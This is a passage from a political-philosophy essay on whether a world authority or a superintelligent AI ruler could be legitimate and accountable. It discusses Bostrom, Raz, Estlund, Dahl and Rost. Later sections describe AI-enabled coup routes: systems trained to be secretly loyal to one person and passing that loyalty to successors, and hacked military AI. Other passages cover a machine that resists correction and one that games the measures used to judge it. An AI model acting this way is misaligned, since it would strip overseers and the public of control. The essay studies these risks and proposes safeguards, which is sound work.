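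Space and evolution are very long-term problems, so there may be plenty of time to argue about them. Managing them would also require much more control than managing arms races. An authority has to control weapons to stop a war, but directing evolution would require it to influence who or what could reproduce, for as long as competition continued. Many people who would accept a world authority over nuclear missiles would see that as tyranny.

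### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom developed the argument from danger much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

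Nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and metal. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people.

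The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has done enough to leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
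- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when they affect vital national security interests.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

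| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction, and a few people want to | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states have strong incentives to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement |
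| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people misjudge a hidden risk | More caution before anyone goes ahead |

Global governance would not be enough to prevent a Type 0 disaster, because by definition the people in charge would have gone ahead with the technology that caused it even if they had been perfectly coordinated. A world authority might be more careful than competing states, but if it misjudged the risk, nobody could stop it.

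Bostrom considers two alternatives to stronger government. He thinks halting all technological development would be unrealistic, and so harmful that he would count it as a catastrophe in itself. Making people less destructive would not help much against Type 1 dangers. He estimates that halving the number of potential attackers, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely, the range spans six powers of ten. Halving the number of potential attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% of that range.

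That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. A single country that refused to take part could endanger everyone else. In his view, even an admirable state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists, and other states would have grounds for complaint.

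He considers the drawbacks of such a system well known and says little about them. He claims only a "pro tanto" reason for building one, meaning a reason that other reasons could outweigh. He notes that the system might make totalitarianism more likely, and suggests designing it so that several independent parties must give permission before anyone can use it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis supports less than a full singleton. A singleton also controls matters such as taxation, whereas a vulnerable world requires only an authority that can settle the most dangerous disputes and suppress acts that almost everyone condemns. But to do this reliably, the authority would have to prevail over any state, even one that believed its survival was at stake. An authority that powerful could probably take control of taxation too.

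The hypothesis also does not require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom says that, for this argument, one superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. A conquering state could therefore meet every requirement of the argument from danger and still violate everything Kant meant by public law.

### Could states simply cooperate?

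In his Cato Institute essay, Somin replies that global problems don't require a global government. The 1987 Montreal Protocol greatly reduced the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization has lowered trade barriers while limiting its members' sovereignty only modestly. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, so an agreement among these five could achieve a great deal even if every other country ignored it.

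He also has a theoretical reason for optimism. In a small group, each member knows that the arrangement will probably collapse if it stops contributing, leaving nothing to free-ride on. Powers may still honestly disagree about what to do. But that can also happen inside a world government, and disagreement may be useful if the proposed action is a bad idea.

Bostrom's counterexample is nuclear disarmament. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they were in danger of annihilation, and they could have reduced the danger and saved trillions of dollars by getting rid of most of their weapons. Although they were about as small a group as possible, together they built up a stockpile of 70,000 warheads, and decades of effort have brought only limited disarmament.

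The difference seems to be what a cheating country can gain. A country that secretly kept making ozone-destroying chemicals would save some money but could not use them to conquer anyone, whereas one that secretly kept its nuclear weapons while everyone else disarmed could dictate terms to the world. Somin's reasoning works when a defector destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy, but it fails when cheating becomes more rewarding because the others have kept their word.

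Somin could answer that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which he largely credits to deterrence. But Bostrom points out that deterrence depended on technology. Each Cold War superpower had missiles on submarines that the other was thought unable to find, so neither could strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, the two might have gone to war out of fear.

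### Why agreements about AI might fail

Regulating AI could be more like controlling nuclear weapons than protecting the ozone layer. Suppose several powers agree to stop developing AI beyond a certain point. Each gets a benefit worth 10 if everyone complies, and nothing if the others catch it cheating in time to stop it. A power that could gain 15 by cheating successfully would do better to comply as long as the chance of being caught was above one in three. If success was worth 100, the chance would have to be above 90%, and if it was worth 1,000, above 99%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it is so hard to regulate a technology that could give one power a decisive strategic advantage, and why inspections good enough for a trade agreement might be useless here.

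Inspections would also be difficult to carry out. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs rare materials and large, distinctive facilities. Developers of advanced AI also need a lot of chips and electricity, which inspectors could measure, but the same data centre can train a dangerous model or run a bank's software. More efficient methods may let a smaller, better-hidden facility do the same work. Inspectors who looked closely enough to be sure how a data centre was being used might learn secrets that would help a rival. Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for redacting METR's assessment.

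Rapid AI progress makes this worse, because inspectors have to detect cheating before it succeeds. If AI capability doubled every month, an annual inspection would be far too slow. Negotiations might also take too long. Bostrom notes that countries need time to be convinced, settle the details and overcome opposition at home, and that by the time the last one is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. Protection might be needed very soon after everyone sees the danger, or even before.

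The gain from defecting depends partly on what people believe about alignment. If every government thought a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, none would gain much by building one first. Agreement becomes harder if one government thinks it can control a superintelligence, or fears that a more reckless rival will build one anyway. Bostrom warns that a race could force the leading developer to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

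There are also reasons for hope. Few countries can build the most advanced AI, so Somin's point about small groups applies. AI could help countries verify or enforce an agreement, though a treaty that no state could defy might itself be a singleton. Somin similarly warns that powerful global governance institutions could become a world state in all but name. Ordinary cooperation is probably enough for trade and many environmental problems, but for a fast race to superintelligence, the agreements most likely to hold are those that come closest to creating a world authority.

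### What necessity can justify

Even if humanity needs a common power to survive, that need doesn't determine who should hold the power. The United States, China, the Security Council and a machine could all claim to meet the need. If being able to meet it gave a claimant the right to rule, the strongest would usually win, and its right would rest on its strength.

Kant argues that necessity permits individuals to force one another to form a state. The philosopher Thomas Carson extends this argument to states and proposes that the great powers unite and compel the rest to join them. Kleingeld replies that citizens of the states forced to join would lose their power to govern themselves. A threat of extinction weakens her reply, because a catastrophe that killed those citizens would also end their self-government. But the threat would justify only the force needed to remove it, and a state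 that could prevent others from building a weapon would not need to write their laws.

The amount of power that necessity justifies therefore depends on the danger. Bostrom's argument covers a few catastrophic technologies, and Tännsjö's covers global warming. Cabrera's world government would have far wider tasks, including reducing poverty and discrimination. Humanity could survive even if no one carried out those tasks, so the government would have to justify them by appealing to rights. Bostrom also says that a period of vulnerability ends if people invent an affordable defence. An authority justified only by necessity would then lose its claim to rule.

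Someone also has to decide whether the danger is real, whether a treaty would be enough and when the emergency is over. If a dominant power decides these questions for everyone, it judges its own case and has a strong interest in finding that the world still needs it.

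## The claim that a superintelligent ruler could be legitimate because it rules well

Supporters of a superintelligent ruler can argue that if several candidates could provide the common power that humanity needs, the right to rule belongs to whichever would govern best. They can add that a machine far more capable than any parliament would govern best. They don't need to show that anyone agreed to its rule or could end it.

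A careful version of this argument starts from reasons people already have, not from the idea that intelligence gives a right to rule. Almost everyone has reason not to infect their neighbours, to leave a habitable planet to their grandchildren and to pay a fair share towards the roads. People often act on these reasons badly, because they misjudge the facts, can't tell what others will do or favour themselves. A machine that could predict an epidemic street by street, and tell each household when to stay home, would help people do what they already had reason to do.

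### Raz's conditions

On Raz's account of authority as a service, this kind of help can give a ruler the right to rule. He sets two main conditions. The first, the normal justification condition, is that people do better by following the ruler than by relying on themselves. The second, the independence condition, is that the matter is one where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. A state agency that picked better spouses than people pick for themselves might meet the first condition, but most people would say it failed the second.

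Raz's theory also requires that subjects be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate, a condition that Placani explains and criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Under this condition, a ruler could govern superbly and still have no authority over people who had no way of finding that out.

Authority of this kind varies from person to person and from subject to subject. In an earlier book, *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be under the government's authority on the safety of drugs because she knows as much as its officials do. Few people would be exempt from a superintelligence's authority in this way, since it would know more about drugs than any pharmacologist. If only the first condition mattered, it might have more authority, over more people, than any government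 in history.

The independence condition could limit that authority, but it would protect fewer decisions as the machine improved, unless some decisions belong to people no matter how much better the machine would make them. Someone should probably choose her own career even if a machine would choose slightly better, but this is less clear if the machine's choice would give her twenty more years of healthy life.

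A democrat could reply that making laws together is one of the protected matters. A ruling machine would then fail Raz's test, however good its laws were. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception can't fully explain democratic authority, because democratic decisions may bind people for reasons beyond good results. A follower of Raz could answer him with the independence condition, but would then have to give up the idea that good results alone could make a machine's rule legitimate.

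### Expertise and authority

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. He denies that this gives those people a right to rule, and he calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies to a would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

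In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter mentions Stephen Darwall's related complaint that Raz doesn't separate expertise from authority clearly enough. An accountant may know exactly how a client should invest, and the client may be foolish to ignore her advice, but ignoring it would not be disobedience.

Estlund uses religion to argue that authority requires more than knowledge. If one religion were true, its followers would know best how people should live. If that knowledge gave them authority, they would be entitled to rule everyone who mistakenly doubted them. Estlund thinks a justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. The views of crazy or vicious people don't count as qualified, but many views that are reasonable and wrong do.

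In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the test of general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy was right. Estlund had conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan's reply doesn't supply the principle Estlund was asking for, which would connect knowledge to power.

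Estlund's test wouldn't rule out a superintelligent ruler in every case. If a machine had correctly predicted a thousand earthquakes, it would be unreasonable to ignore its next warning, and its authority to order an evacuation might pass the test. But those predictions wouldn't show that it was right about euthanasia or the moral status of animals, so a Catholic and a utilitarian could both trust its earthquake warnings completely and still reasonably doubt its moral judgments.

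A defender of superintelligent rule could also use Estlund's own theory of why democracies have authority. He argues that people can come under an authority they never accepted if refusing it would have been wrong, an idea he calls normative consent. If you have helped me a great deal and now need help with your garage, I may be obliged to work under your direction even if I selfishly say no. Similarly, if only a superintelligence could prevent a series of engineered plagues, refusing its authority might be wrong, in which case people would be under its authority even if they refused.

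Estlund applies his theory of normative consent to democracy partly because he conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement would serve justice better in a way that all qualified points of view could accept. A superintelligence might be the first serious counterexample. But Estlund adds that normative consent creates only a duty to obey, which doesn't by itself justify forcing people to comply. Supporters of a superintelligent ruler would need a further argument for its use of force, which a singleton can hardly do without.

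### Guardians who aren't human

Plato wanted wise and public-spirited guardians to rule. *On Democracy*, by the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998), calls this idea the major rival to democracy throughout its history. In his earlier *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl explains that guardians would need moral knowledge, knowledge of how to bring about the public good, and the will to pursue it. He concludes that no adults are so much better qualified than the rest that they should have complete and final authority. That conclusion is about people, so it leaves open whether a machine might qualify.

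Some of Dahl's reasons would have much less force against a machine. He doubts that any group has expert answers to questions such as how best to help the jobless or how large an army a country needs. Peter doubts that political authority can rest on expertise, because robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political questions. A superintelligence might have such expertise. Dahl also expects guardians to become despots within a few years or generations through greed, nepotism and love of power. A machine has no relatives to promote and no use for personal wealth. It might have acquired bad aims in training, but that would be a failure of alignment, which is a different problem from corruption and might have a technical solution.

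His point about people without a vote would also change under a superintelligent ruler. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1861 whether members of Parliament ever looked at a question through the eyes of a working man. Mill accused them of ignorance rather than malice, because no one in Parliament could tell them what such a life was like. A machine could talk to every worker every day. It might understand their interests better than an elected politician does, but the workers would still have no way to make it act on what it heard.

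Dahl's argument about ends doesn't depend on human weakness. Saving a wilderness may put miners out of work, and spending on people alive now may leave later generations worse off. Even if a machine could forecast exactly how many jobs would be lost and how many species would survive, someone would still have to decide how many jobs a forest was worth. Some philosophers think such questions have true answers that a superintelligence could discover. If they are right, the machine might be a moral expert too, and the dispute would return to Estlund's question of whether expertise gives anyone the right to rule.

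Dahl asks who would write the guardians' constitution, who would choose the first guardians and how anyone would dismiss them. These practical questions would be at least as hard to answer if the ruler were a machine. The people who trained it would have chosen its aims, or at least the process that produced them. Its subjects would therefore live under those people's choices, possibly for centuries, even if the machine carried them out with perfect honesty.

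Dahl's solution is to keep experts "on tap, not on top". A machine that only advised an elected government would formally fit this rule. But *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people would come to let a superintelligence shape political decisions unconditionally, because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement. This may be too pessimistic, since voters often ignore economists. Still, if a parliament rejected the machine's advice on a flood and thousands of people drowned, it would find it hard to reject the next recommendation.

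### Rost's six tests

In the modest version of machine rule that Rost examines, a superintelligence has authority over a defined area, such as monitoring existential risks or checking that countries comply with treaties. National and local governments keep all other powers. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve the machine's role, and its mandate continues only if they periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the machine is minimally aligned, meaning that it at least tries to do its job.

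These assumptions are generous and describe an arrangement much weaker than a singleton. Rost judges it on six dimensions, illustrating each with an existing human institution. A proposal that fails on any one dimension is inadequate.

| Dimension | Human comparison | Problem for a superintelligent authority | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing | Citizens can't follow its reasons | Structural, needs new theory |
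| Accountability | Central banks | Explanation, questioning and sanctions all weaken together | Contingent |
| Corrigibility (whether people can correct it or shut it down) | Emergency powers | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this | Contingent |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | The gap in ability gives it uncontrolled power | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity (whether it acts only where lower levels can't) | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Its superior performance keeps widening its role | Structural, open to better design |
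| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural, open to better design |

A failure is contingent if it depends on the present state of technology and structural if it would remain in any version of the proposal. Independent courts could still enforce the limits of the mandate, and several AI systems could share the work so that no single breakdown would be fatal. We need new theories of legitimacy and non-domination because existing theories of public reason and non-domination assume that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds.

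Corrigibility seems to involve a contradiction. A machine that could resist correction will accept it only if its goals lead it to, and giving it such goals is the alignment problem again. The alternatives are to build constraints that no degree of intelligence could get around, which nobody has managed for that level of intelligence, or to make the machine too weak to resist, in which case it isn't the superintelligence the proposal requires. Rost leaves open the possibility that the machine might reason its way to accepting correction, because it would govern better if people trusted it.

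### Why central banks are different

Many democracies give substantial power to unelected experts. Politicians are tempted to boost the economy before an election even if inflation follows, so legislatures hand monetary policy to a central bank. The bank publishes minutes, its governor has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians choose the next governor. A defender of machine rule could present a superintelligence as a more capable central bank with a wider remit.

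Rost replies that the bank's checks work because legislators can judge its performance for themselves. They have economists on their staff, and anyone can see whether prices are rising. This also lets one check make up for another. If the minutes are vague, a committee can demand a better explanation, and if that explanation is poor, politicians can appoint someone else.

Every check on a superintelligent ruler would depend on people being able to assess it independently. Publishing its reasoning would help only if somebody could understand it, and questioning it would help only if somebody could tell a good answer from a bad one. Legislators could threaten to replace it, but only effectively if they could tell when it deserved replacement and it couldn't evade them. The public would also need to be able to assess it in order to accept its reasons and contest its decisions, so legitimacy,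 accountability and non-domination would all fail if nobody could.

Rost calls the failure of accountability contingent, but admits that this label may understate the problem if all three parts of accountability fail for the same reason. This is the most useful idea in the paper, and it makes the table's classification look too neat.

### Hidden reasons and reasons too hard to follow

The case against the machine's legitimacy depends on a distinction between opaque reasoning, which people can't see, and incomprehensible reasoning, which they couldn't follow even if they inspected every step. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and didn't allow it to determine sentences. Disclosing the method would have removed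 the opacity, because COMPAS is a simple statistical model. A 200-page legal judgment is difficult but not incomprehensible, since a patient reader could work through it.

Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways that people understand. This argument seems to overlook that finding an answer is often much harder than checking one, as with a sudoku. A machine might search through billions of possible water treaties by methods that nobody could follow, and then defend the best one in twenty pages that any parliament could understand. It would keep its advantage because the advantage comes from the search. The twenty pages might leave out a treaty that suited some countries better, so incomprehensibility would still be a problem, but a smaller one than Rost suggests.

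Rawls's standard may also be easier to meet than it looks, because it applies to the essentials of the constitution and doesn't require citizens to understand every decision made under them. Most voters couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they can understand why it should set them. Citizens might similarly endorse a constitution that gave a machine control of pandemic defence if they had good evidence that it did the job well.

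### Judging a ruler by results

That evidence would have to come from the machine's record, which Raz's account also requires. Anyone can see some results, such as whether their children have enough to eat or how many people in their village have died. If hunger and murder nearly disappeared within ten years, people would have strong evidence that the machine was competent, even if its policies made no sense to them.

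Rost sees two difficulties in judging how well a powerful machine rules. The machine changes so much at once that nobody can tell how things would have gone without it, and it can anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. Choosing better measures doesn't solve the second problem, because the machine may be the only one able to tell whether a measure still reflects what people care about.

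The first difficulty is worst for rare disasters. Suppose a ruler reports that it has cut the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. If the report is true, the chance of fifty years without a catastrophe is about 95%. If the ruler has achieved nothing, the chance is still about 60%. Fifty years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely in the first case as in the second, and even three hundred would be only about 15 times as likely.

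Rost suggests confining such a machine to areas where people can assess outcomes. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the main argument for a world authority. Bostrom wants one to prevent catastrophes that might happen once or never, which leaves people few outcomes to assess. A machine could prove itself by running hospitals or railways, which don't need a singleton. Success there would be some evidence that it could also prevent a nuclear war, but an AI that runs railways well could still be wrong about deterrence.

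### AI systems that check one another

If people can't assess the machine on their own, other AI systems might help them. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI that is better than people at a task. In one proposal, two AIs argue opposite sides and a human judges the debate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for this method as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress only in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods in production.

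*LLM Wardens* (2026) tested an AI adviser that watches a conversation in which another AI is trying to manipulate someone. The adviser can only warn the person, not block messages, but it significantly reduced the manipulator's success rate, even when the adviser was an ordinary model with no special training. A weaker AI may therefore be able to protect people from a stronger one, at least when the stronger one is no more capable than today's models.

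*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. It cautions that copies of one model can all make the same mistake, and that people probably can't review AI output as fast as AI produces it. If AI also helps build the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI, those systems are no longer independent of what they oversee.

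Using several AI auditors helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three auditors each miss 10% of serious abuses. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one abuse in a thousand. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5% of abuses, they will all miss slightly more than 5%, and adding a hundred more auditors with the same blind spot would hardly help. Auditors from rival developers, trained on different data, would be safer, but a singleton that controlled all AI development would have to preserve that rivalry deliberately.

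Mutual auditing would make the system more resilient, but it might not make people any freer. If the auditors could only publish reports, the ruler could ignore them. If they could overrule the ruler, they and the ruler would together be the agency at the top, and people would be subject to a committee of superintelligences instead of one. People would have real protection only if they could act on an auditor's warning.

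### Whether one failure is enough

Rost requires a proposal to pass on all six dimensions, but admits that existing institutions don't satisfy all of them perfectly. In the European Union, for example, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law should be left to the member states. If they muster a third of the votes, the Commission must review the draft, but it may then keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, including strikes. The Commission withdrew it, saying it lacked support among governments, but didn't accept the parliaments' objections. This check fails by a strict standard, yet few people conclude that the EU has no right to make laws.

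If imperfect institutions can be legitimate, a machine should not have to pass all six tests either. Buchanan and Keohane's case for a standard below full justice supports the same conclusion. The number of tests a machine fails is also weak evidence by itself, because someone who accepts Raz's theory would not treat non-domination as a separate requirement. To the objection that an undemocratic ruler was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, Rost replies that human institutions get varied results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that legitimacy depends on all six.

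A better rule would be to ask whether anything compensates for each failure. Courts, elections and newspapers partly compensate for the EU's weak parliamentary check, and a government that strongly objects can leave the Union, as the United Kingdom did. Under this rule, the finding about central banks matters more than the count of four failures out of six, because a superintelligence that nobody could assess would weaken all the checks that might otherwise compensate for one another. If people could still judge the superintelligence's results and remove it, a few incomprehensible decisions might be no worse than a central bank's vague minutes.

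## Whether a ruler with no equal can be held accountable

If people ruled the singleton and AI only carried out their orders, other people could understand the rulers' reasons, which would remove one of the worst difficulties with rule by a superintelligence. But on Bovens's definition, the rulers would be accountable only if they might face consequences when their explanations weren't good enough. No foreign power could impose consequences on a singleton, so they would have to come from people living under it.

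### Replacing the rulers and ending the order

By definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, including internal ones. This doesn't rule out accountability, because the people in charge of an order can be removed without threatening the order itself. British voters dismissed John Major's government in 1997, and the British state continued. If the voters of a world republic dismissed their president, the republic would also carry on under somebody else.

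A singleton must be able to prevent every threat to its supremacy. In a world republic, the real threat would be a president who lost an election and refused to leave, so the republic would need the power to remove its rulers to count as a singleton. In a personal dictatorship, by contrast, the dictator is the agency at the top, and anyone able to depose him would be a threat he couldn't prevent.

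People might also want to end the order itself. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton only to have the power to prevent threats, not to use it, so a world republic could let its citizens dissolve it by a two-thirds vote and still be a singleton until they did. But a province that wanted to leave against the wishes of the rest would have to persuade them or go to court.

### Elections, courts and separated powers

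An election can remove a government only if voters know roughly what it has done, opponents are free to organise, the count is honest and the loser leaves office. Losers leave partly because they expect soldiers and civil servants to obey the winner.

Advanced AI could undermine these conditions without anyone cancelling an election. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) imagine a head of state with exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at political strategy. His party wins landslides with targeted messages, he prosecutes opponents selectively, and eventually he dissolves the legislature. They also compare revenue from AI to revenue from oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they don't depend on their citizens' taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI projects might likewise have less reason to care whether its citizens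 prospered.

AI could change who the voters are. Forethought points out that a country might multiply its population very quickly by creating digital citizens. The fastest-growing country could then take control under a system of one person, one vote. Forethought would prevent this by fixing each country's share of the vote in advance, but it concedes that these shares could eventually become very disproportionate to population.

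Courts depend on other people to carry out their rulings. When the governor of Arkansas used troops to keep black pupils out of a school in Little Rock in 1957, President Eisenhower sent the army to enforce the law. If a world court ruled against the world's president, no higher official could send troops to enforce the ruling, so the court would need soldiers willing to act against their own commander.

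An army of machines that refused unlawful orders could make a court much stronger. But Davidson and colleagues ask what such machines should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. If the machines were trained to always follow the president's reading of the law, the court would lose every serious dispute with the president, and the people who trained the machines would have decided that outcome in advance.

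Dividing power between governments makes it harder for one person to take all of it. Forethought illustrates this with a simple model, in which the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four such leaders must cooperate to turn a coalition into an autocracy, the chance that all four have these impulses is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' impulses are independent, but a war or an economic collapse might affect several of them at once. If one leader's turn to authoritarianism raised the chance for each of the others to 50%, the chance for all four would be 2.5%, about sixteen times as high.

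The separate parts of a government also need their own means of acting. A legislature that relied on the executive's AI to analyse budgets and investigate complaints might see only what the executive wanted it to see.

### What happens when nobody can refuse an order

Elections, courts and separated powers work only if some people will disobey a ruler who ignores these limits. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

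Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and this dependence spreads some power through society. A leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to him. He might do so openly, since a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to want machines that obey.

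The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems could do the same to their successors, until AI loyal to him was running the army's weapons. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack the army's machines or build an army of their own.

The report estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers.

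The argument concerns AI far more advanced than what existed when the report came out in April 2025, and it does not cover how many leaders would want to seize power. Human refusal has also been unreliable protection. Between 1950 and 2010, more than 200 coups succeeded with human soldiers, and some needed only a few battalions. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

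Machines that reliably obeyed the constitution might protect a democracy better than human soldiers do. But whoever could retrain them could change the loyalty of the whole army at once. A plotter who needs human soldiers has to win over officers one by one, and any of them might report him.

Popular revolt also depends on people refusing to cooperate. A strike hurts a ruler who needs the strikers' work, and an unarmed crowd can win if soldiers won't fire on it. A ruler with AI workers and robot soldiers would have less to fear from either. Davidson and colleagues note that if the coup leaders controlled only one country, outsiders could still stop them from making their power permanent. Leaders who dominated the whole world could make it permanent, and anyone who captured a singleton would dominate the world immediately.

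### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

The report recommends rules against using AI for coups, technical measures to enforce those rules, and wider sharing of control over AI. The table lists its main proposals for military AI and what each would require in a world state.

| Route to a coup | Proposed safeguard | What a world state would need |
|---|---|---|
| One leader commands all the military AI | Orders pass through several officials or need their joint approval, possibly with a court veto | Officials whom the leader can't replace at will |
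| Military AI has secret loyalties | Several independent AI projects help to design it, and auditors examine the models, training data and code | More than one leading AI developer |
| Someone hacks the military AI | Defenders get the best hacking tools first and use them to secure critical systems, while several people monitor them | Defenders who don't rely on the attacker's AI |
| Someone secretly builds a new army | Several government bodies oversee weapons research and any factory that could quickly switch to weapons | Inspectors with access to every site |

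AI systems should alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. Developers should store a digital fingerprint of each model in several safe places, so others can detect later tampering.

Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a country might bar fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on its own citizens and leave any human uprising to human soldiers. In a world state everyone is a citizen, so under this rule autonomous weapons could fight only other machines. Soldiers would regain the power to refuse orders to put down an uprising. But if enough of them refused during a large revolt, the state might fall, so it might no longer be a singleton.

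The report acknowledges that a leader on the way to absolute power could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that a government can't rewrite a private company's terms of service by itself, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The first argument would not apply if the singleton owned the AI companies.

The report also advises governments not to centralise AI development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. This conflicts with the argument that a singleton is needed to avert danger, because a world authority that shut down every rival AI project to prevent a race would also eliminate the systems that could check its own.

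### Pettit's test and the dispute among republicans

For Pettit, popular control distinguishes a government from a master. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he requires that citizens share this control equally, that it shape what the government does, and that it not depend on the government's goodwill. He relies partly on people's readiness to resist to meet the last requirement. If a singleton's rulers could crush any protest with machines and no other body could stop them, they would hold elections only because they chose to, and their government would fail Pettit's test even if it had held fair elections for a century.

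People can have equal control and still lose some decisions. Pettit thinks they should be able to regard a loss as bad luck rather than as a sign that a hostile will is in charge. That would be difficult for a permanent minority. Iceland has about one in every 20,000 of the world's people, so Icelanders could lose every vote on fishing for generations, even though their votes counted as much as anyone else's. They would need courts or protected local powers as well as votes.

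Republicans who share Pettit's ideal disagree about whether a world state would secure non-domination or destroy it. Supporters can argue that some states already dominate others. If a poor country gets all its gas from a powerful neighbour, the neighbour dominates it even while the gas keeps flowing, because it could cut off the supply. The poor country's citizens can't vote in the neighbour's elections, so they need a common authority to control the neighbour's power over them. Opponents can reply that this authority would be more powerful than any state it controlled. Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, lists José Luis Martí among the supporters of a democratic world state, and Pettit among the many philosophers who say their principles don't require one.

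According to the political theorist Miriam Ronzoni, whom Koenig-Archibugi cites, republicans disagree because each emphasises only one or two of three aims: bringing informal power under rules, avoiding too much concentration of power, and keeping citizens active and vigilant. A world state could control the informal power of rich countries and companies well, but it would concentrate power more than any existing state does. AI makes that concentration more dangerous, because rules do less to restrain a ruler who needs nobody's cooperation. Koenig-Archibugi argues that philosophy alone can't show how well an institution would serve these aims, and that the debate has used too little evidence.

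### Could a world democracy work?

Somin expects voters to understand a world government even less than they understand their own. In his essay for the Cato Institute, he points out that American voters often can't name the three branches of their federal government or say which party controls the legislature. He thinks demagogues can use this ignorance to overthrow a democracy.

But voters might have almost as much reason to keep informed about a world government as about a national one. One vote among 150 million is already very unlikely to decide an election, so people would lose little influence if it became one vote among five billion. Voters also need less knowledge to dismiss a government than to design a policy. They have to notice that things have gone badly, know whom to blame and have someone else to vote for. Knowing whom to blame may be the hardest part, since a world federation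 would add another layer of officials.

India is an encouraging example. Indira Gandhi had jailed her opponents and censored the press, but in 1977, when most Indians couldn't read, they voted her out and she left office.

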